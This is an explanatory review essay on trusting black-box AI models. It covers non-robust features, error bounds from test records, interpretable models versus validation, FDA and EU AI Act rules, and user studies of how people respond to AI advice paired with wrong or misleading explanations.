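They also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction, but its reliability doesn't settle what they should do. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

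### Predictive features that people cannot see

The defenders of the record have another argument, which is that evidence can be good even if no person would recognise it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether image classifiers learn from such evidence. They define a feature as any number *f*(x) computed from a picture x. If the label *y* is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it tends to have the same sign as the label:

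average of *y* · *f*(x) > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

average of [minimum over δ of *y* · *f*(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to classify pictures. They made tiny changes to training pictures so that an existing network misclassified them, and replaced each label with the network's wrong answer, so that a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

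| Training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | Accuracy, part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for every picture in a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The networks in this row still did far better than chance, so they must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helped with ordinary pictures.

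Researchers disagree about what that something is. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some of the tiny changes that fool networks don't use non-robust features, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for.

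The experiment is good evidence that a reason can be useful even if it is unfamiliar. But the test pictures came from the same collections as the originals, so a feature could predict their labels by picking up a quirk of the collection. A hospital's scanner marks, for example, are also predictive, and a person may not notice them either.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on features that people can't perceive. Producing such an explanation would require changing how the model is trained.

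### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose a model makes no errors on 300 test cases. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model makes no errors on 300 cases, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1%, because a model with a higher error rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. For *n* cases without an error, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

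This bound holds whatever evidence the model uses, which is the strength of a record. But it applies only to cases drawn from the same population as the 300. Suppose a model is wrong on every X-ray from a portable scanner but right on all others at the test hospital, where portable scanners produce 0.5% of X-rays. Its error rate there is below 1%, and it has a 22% chance of a perfect score on 300 cases (0.995³⁰⁰). At a hospital where 20% of X-rays come from portable scanners, its error rate is at least 20%.

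The bound is much weaker for any small group within the 300. If only 15 of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung without a chest drain, a perfect score on those 15 gives an upper bound of 18% on the error rate for such cases. Repeated images of the same patients provide less evidence than the same number of images from different patients. Picking the best of many models also weakens the evidence. Out of 100 models that each have a 1% error rate, about five would get all 300 right by luck.

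### What a record leaves out

People who know what a model relies on can predict failures in untested conditions. For example, anyone who knew that the horse classifier relied on source tags could predict that a tag pasted onto a car might fool it. But such predictions depend on how accurate and complete that knowledge is, and a model may have other shortcuts that nobody has found.

A record also doesn't show which answers are wrong. Jacovi and Miller describe a model that is right half the time on a yes/no task but whose errors follow a pattern. If it is right 90% of the time for one group and 10% for another, a user who knows this can rely on it for the first group. A record broken down by group would also reveal that pattern, so the example supports detailed records as much as explanations. A faithful explanation could be more useful in a single unusual case. If it showed that a pneumonia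 diagnosis was based on a metal marker, the doctor could disregard it.

People often have to combine a model's output with their own information, which is difficult if they don't know what the output already reflects. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, commercial software used in US courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its scores leave out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. A radiologist faces a similar problem if a model's output may already reflect the presence of a chest drain as evidence of a collapsed lung.

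A person contesting a decision needs to know more than the model's average accuracy. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of the forms will have at least one. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%. A court could correct an entry and rerun the software without understanding how it works, but a defendant who objects to the rule the software applies needs to know that rule.

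Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors take responsibility for MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain, and that people also explain their own decisions after the fact. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody would be accountable for a black box, but it doesn't give a patient grounds to dispute a particular diagnosis.

Reasons also matter to people who want to learn from a model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

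Knowing what a model relied on doesn't show what causes the outcome. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. The model was useful for predicting deaths under the care patients usually received, but using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. People who defend relying on a record of correct answers take this as a reason to validate a model for one specific use. But seeing what the model relied on also exposed the danger before anyone acted on its scores.

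### Interpretable models or more testing

Rudin distrusts explanations added to a black box and wants developers to use models that people can understand directly. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also distrust such explanations, but they recommend thorough validation and caution against requiring explanations as a condition of clinical use.

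Rudin argues that an explanation added to a model must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, users can't tell when. Heatmaps also show only which part of an image a network uses, not how the network uses it. In her example, one picture of a dog produces essentially the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

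Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. This is strong evidence for tables of meaningful facts, but an X-ray consists of pixels. For image models, Rudin makes the more modest claim that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, not that anyone could check the model as they can check three rules. Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI.

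Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. However, *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using these methods to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The discovery of the source tag supports this use. An auditor can compare many heatmaps and then test a suspicion by editing pictures, whereas a doctor with one patient has to decide whether to believe one heatmap.

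*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, finds that explanation methods remain unstable and only partly faithful. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit such criticisms and defend the need for explanations.

### Evidence that can stand in for the reasons

When nobody knows a model's reasons, testers can choose conditions in which wrong reasons are likely to produce wrong answers. Each of these checks misses something:

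| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at other sites | Reliance on one hospital's scanners or markers | Shortcuts that also work at the new site, such as chest drains |
| Results by subgroup | Frequent errors in a small group of patients | Groups that nobody recorded |
| Removing or swapping the image | Answers that come from the text | Reliance on the wrong part of the image |
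| Monitoring in use | Failures that begin after a change in patients or equipment | Errors in cases that nobody checks |

Testing at another site helps most when the site differs in relevant ways, such as its scanners and practices, because a similar hospital mainly adds more cases from the same population. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, calls for prospective validation as well, which tests a model on new patients as they arrive. It also warns that accuracy, faithful explanations and benefit to patients are different properties, so evidence of one can't replace evidence of the others.

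Each subgroup needs enough cases for its results to be informative. If a model makes no errors on 15 patients, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its error rate is still about 18%. A model that passes an image-swap test may still be relying on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, so testers have to edit or compare images for each shortcut they suspect.

Jacovi and Miller consider data from actual use the most representative, but testers can't control which cases occur and may never learn the correct answers. Small samples also make problems hard to notice. Suppose a hospital checks 100 answers a month and investigates if it finds three or more errors. If a new scanner raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, the hospital will miss the problem in 42% of months. At the old error rate, it would have had a false alarm in 8% of months.

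### What regulators ask for

The US FDA's advice on AI in medical devices is mostly about evidence of performance. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (7 January 2025) covers both validation before sale and monitoring afterwards. It suggests that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, including by race, ethnicity, sex and age. These recommendations aren't binding, and the final version won't be either.

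The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes proposals that include testing a device's competence on benchmarks, confirming it clinically, and then monitoring the device in proportion to its risk. Such benchmarks would need controls with missing or swapped images. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the discussion paper is not guidance and sets no expectations for manufacturers. MedTech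 Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Manufacturers must train and test the system on data that is sufficiently representative of the people and setting it is meant for. They must state the system's accuracy, report its performance for specific groups where appropriate, and monitor it after sale. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output and override it.

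Under the 2024 text, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the 2027 date may change.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to a separate list of uses, such as emergency patient triage and credit scoring. It doesn't extend to a diagnosis merely because the software used to make it is a high-risk medical device.

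## How people respond to correct advice with a wrong explanation

An explanation that shows what a model relied on can make people distrust a bad model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without any.

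The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that estimates which parts of a picture a prediction depended on by fitting a simple model around that prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work well in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

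The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures again without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the pictures for longer. But nearly all the students ended up naming the right feature, and extra time alone is unlikely to explain that.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people without technical training to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One scored 94.0% on its test set but only 57.3% on pages from other websites. The other scored 88.6% and 69.0%. People who saw explanations of a few predictions usually chose the second, while anyone going by test accuracy would have chosen the first.

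The experimenters had built the classifier to rely on snow and had checked that it did, so the explanations shown to the students gave the real reason for its predictions. A person who reads a VLM's written explanation can't assume that it gives the model's real reason.

### Two opposite harms

When a VLM correctly identifies a traffic light as red but its explanation cites a police officer who isn't in the photograph, a user who checks the photograph may reject the correct answer along with the explanation. Without checking, the user may accept both and trust the model more the next time, when its answer may be wrong.

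The better reaction depends on the model's internal rationale, which the user can't see. If the model relied on the lit lamp, a user who rejects the answer discards a sound judgement. If it really mistook something for an officer, it was right by luck, and the user has good reason to trust it less.

Most experiments on wrong explanations vary only the stated rationale and measure how people respond to the advice, without establishing what the prediction depended on. The usual standard is appropriate reliance, which means avoiding both over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

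### Identifying birds

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify 12 birds each. For each bird, participants gave their own answer, saw a model's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. Everyone saw three birds for each combination of right or wrong advice and right or wrong explanation, so the advice was right half the time. A short test beforehand divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

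About half of them got a written description of the bird. The researchers counted the description as wrong if it included a feature that the predicted species doesn't have, such as a grey head on a Cerulean Warbler. The others got the three training pictures that the software found most similar to the bird. The researchers counted these as wrong if at least two showed a species other than the predicted one.

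Two shares separate the effects on correct and wrong advice:

correct advice taken = switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

wrong advice resisted = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Non-experts took correct advice 26 percentage points less often when the example pictures were wrong than when they were right. For experts the difference was 16 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Wrong descriptions made a difference of only 3 points for non-experts. However, a regression gave borderline evidence (p = 0.05) that the correctness of the text mattered more to non-experts than to experts.

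The pictures probably had more effect because their faults are easier to notice. Anyone can see that three birds look different, but only someone who knows Cerulean Warblers will notice that the grey head is wrong. Morrison and colleagues also attribute the effect to the pictures' inconsistency.

When the model's advice was wrong, example pictures that consistently matched it made experts more likely to give up a correct answer. Experts who had first identified the bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time when the example pictures were wrong, but only 29% of the time when all three matched the model's mistaken answer.

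These are the non-experts' final accuracies over right and wrong advice together:

| Explanation | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Example pictures | 49.3% | 36.7% |

Non-experts had identified only about 6–8% of the birds on their own, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against. Experts working with the model did better than either did alone, even when the explanations were wrong. The tone of the explanation ("definitely" or "might be") made no clear difference to either group.

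The non-experts' suspicion might be reasonable with a model in ordinary use. The software chose the example pictures by comparing numerical features that it had extracted from the images, so examples from three different species may mean that those features don't separate the birds well. In this experiment, however, the mix of species didn't help people judge the advice, because the researchers had fixed the advice to be right half the time whatever the pictures showed.

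### Reading chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, a model suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as absent, possibly present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time.

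Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They were told that these came from four different models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dividing the explanations at the median rating gives four combinations:

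| | Higher-rated explanation | Lower-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice** | Convincing: supports a correct suggestion | Confusing: may lead the user to reject a correct suggestion |
| **Wrong advice** | Misleading: may lead the user to accept a wrong suggestion | Revealing: may help the user notice the error |

In one confusing case, the model correctly suggested aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs) but gave poorly rated explanations, and participants did worse than they would have without explanations. In a misleading case, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but its explanations were good enough to persuade participants.

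Kayser and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for differences between participants and between images. It gave these differences in participants' accuracy, in percentage points:

| Cases | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing | Text against heatmap | +6.6 |
| Confusing | Text against both together | +5.7 |
| Misleading | Text against no explanation | −10.1 |
| All wrong advice | Text against heatmap | −6.2 |
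| All wrong advice | Text against both together | −7.3 |
| Confusing and misleading | Heatmap against no explanation | −4.9 |
| Confusing and misleading | Both together against no explanation | −3.9 |
| Convincing and revealing | Both together against no explanation | +6.3 |

All of these were statistically significant except the 3.9-point drop (p = 0.06). Elsewhere, the paper gives the gain in the last row as 4.3 points.

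Participants were more inclined to agree with suggestions explained in text, whatever the quality of the explanation. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This explains why, in the first two rows, they rejected fewer correct suggestions when a written explanation was poor. The same tendency made them less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Over all the X-rays, the effects cancelled out, and the four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

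Participants' preferences did not match well with what helped them. On average, they ranked text highest and heatmaps lowest, below having no explanation. They also judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

The ratings measured whether an explanation was clinically correct, not whether it was faithful. The model chose the finding first and then generated text to go with it, so a poor explanation revealed little about the evidence behind the finding. Heatmaps are different because the software computes them from the classifier. If the heatmap for a correct suggestion highlighted the wrong part of the chest, the classifier may have been right for the wrong reason, and a doctor had reason to be suspicious. The experiment still counted rejecting the suggestion as an error, because it scored only whether the finding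 was present.

### Whether people check the explanation

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, with answers from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were correct, and six of those came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, which asked for the odd word out, the simulated ChatGPT correctly answered "flowers". The other words were all names of flowers, but the explanation said they were colours.

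The students were less accurate when a correct answer had a misleading explanation than when it had a sound one. The effect was large. A randomly chosen score from the puzzles with sound explanations would be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. Accuracy fell most among the weakest students. Their confidence was not significantly lower (p = 0.086).

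Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the students didn't check the advice because they were satisfied with the explanations. This doesn't fit the result well, because the advice was correct, and a student could only get the puzzle wrong by choosing a different answer.

Their other account is more plausible. They propose an "XAI halo effect" (XAI is explainable AI), in which a bad explanation lowers the user's opinion of good advice. In support of this, the students stuck to their own first answers more when the explanation was misleading. Their steady confidence doesn't show that they missed the fault, since a student who rejects the advice may be just as confident in another answer. With 22 students and different puzzles in each condition, the study, which the researchers call exploratory, can't settle the matter.

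Other evidence shows more directly that people often don't read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict from tables of data whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw a model's suggestion, and then made a final choice. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling readers to pick the incorrect option. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation in 44.8% of cases.

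Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest task, where everyone's first choice was already correct and matched the model's. But a wrong explanation for a correct answer is most likely to go unnoticed in that situation. Participants took about 46% less time over their final choice when the model's answer matched their first. A doctor who has already seen the pneumonia has little reason to study the model's explanation, and so may conclude that the model reads X-rays well.

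### Learning the wrong reasons

People may also learn from an explanation and carry its errors into later work. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with one of four kinds of help, then six more alone. They then described each architectural style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

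The advice was always correct. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and for one group the researchers prompted it to give reasons that didn't fit the style it had named. The groups had 40 people each and did about equally well before they got any help.

| Help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
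| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The advice was always correct, so every error in the three groups that received it was a rejection of correct advice. People rejected the advice on 14.0% of the buildings when the explanations were wrong, 12.1% when there was no explanation, and 7.5% when the explanations were correct. The difference between wrong and correct explanations was significant. However, wrong explanations may have increased rejections only slightly compared with no explanation, and much of the difference may come from correct explanations persuading people to accept the advice.

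On the test without help, the group that had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower than the group that had seen correct ones, but this difference is significant only by the lenient threshold that Spitzer and colleagues use (p = 0.085). It scored just 2.1 points lower than the group that had seen advice alone, which could easily be chance. The experiment is better evidence that correct explanations teach people something than that wrong ones make them worse at the task.

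The descriptions are stronger evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the advice. Their descriptions were also slightly worse than those of the group that had received no help, although they were better at recognising the buildings. They seem to have learned from seeing buildings with the right labels while picking up some of the wrong reasons, and Spitzer and colleagues compare them to Clever Hans.

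Reading wrong explanations didn't noticeably reduce people's trust in the system. On a scale from 0% to 100%, their average trust was 47.1%, compared with 48.8% for those who read correct explanations and 44.7% for those who saw only the advice.

### Whether explanations expose a faulty model

Explanations would be worth some risk if they helped people catch a model's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the listings. Half of the participants also saw the model's own explanations, with no errors added by the researchers, and the other half saw none.

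Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which is not a significant change. The overall gain in accuracy follows from these figures:

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 percentage points

People became more accurate because they agreed more often with a model that was usually right. If their behaviour had changed in the same way with a model that was right on only 25% of the listings, their accuracy would have fallen by about half a point.

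Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. When the two verdicts agreed, people who saw them followed 80.0% of correct advice, compared with 70.8% for people who didn't. But they overrode only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be correct. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made no difference. Mishra and colleagues point out that both verdicts came from the same model and could share mistakes.

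In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), experimenters gave a VQA system some images in full colour and others in greyscale. Participants rated how well it recognised colours, shapes and materials. Explanations didn't help them notice when the system lacked colour information. They generally rated it as more competent when it explained its answers, regardless of how well it performed.

The opposite happened with the wolves and huskies. The graduate students saw which parts of the picture the classifier had used, knew what a spurious correlation was, and had been asked whether they trusted the model. People who read a fluent sentence about an image don't see which parts the model used. But showing people this evidence doesn't always help. In the test by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps did not lead most people to reject the faulty dog-breed classifier.

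Specialists may gain little from explanations beyond the advice itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

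People's trust in a model affects whether they accept its next answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms with a simulated assistant and reported after each case how much they trusted it. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A correct answer with a wrong explanation could raise or lower a doctor's trust, depending on whether the doctor notices the fault.

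Srinivasan and Thomason then varied the explanations based on the user's trust. The assistant gave reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons the advice might be wrong when trust was high. Across this task and a set of science questions, these adjustments reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. The method requires asking users how much they trust the assistant, because the researchers could not estimate trust accurately from how people used the system.
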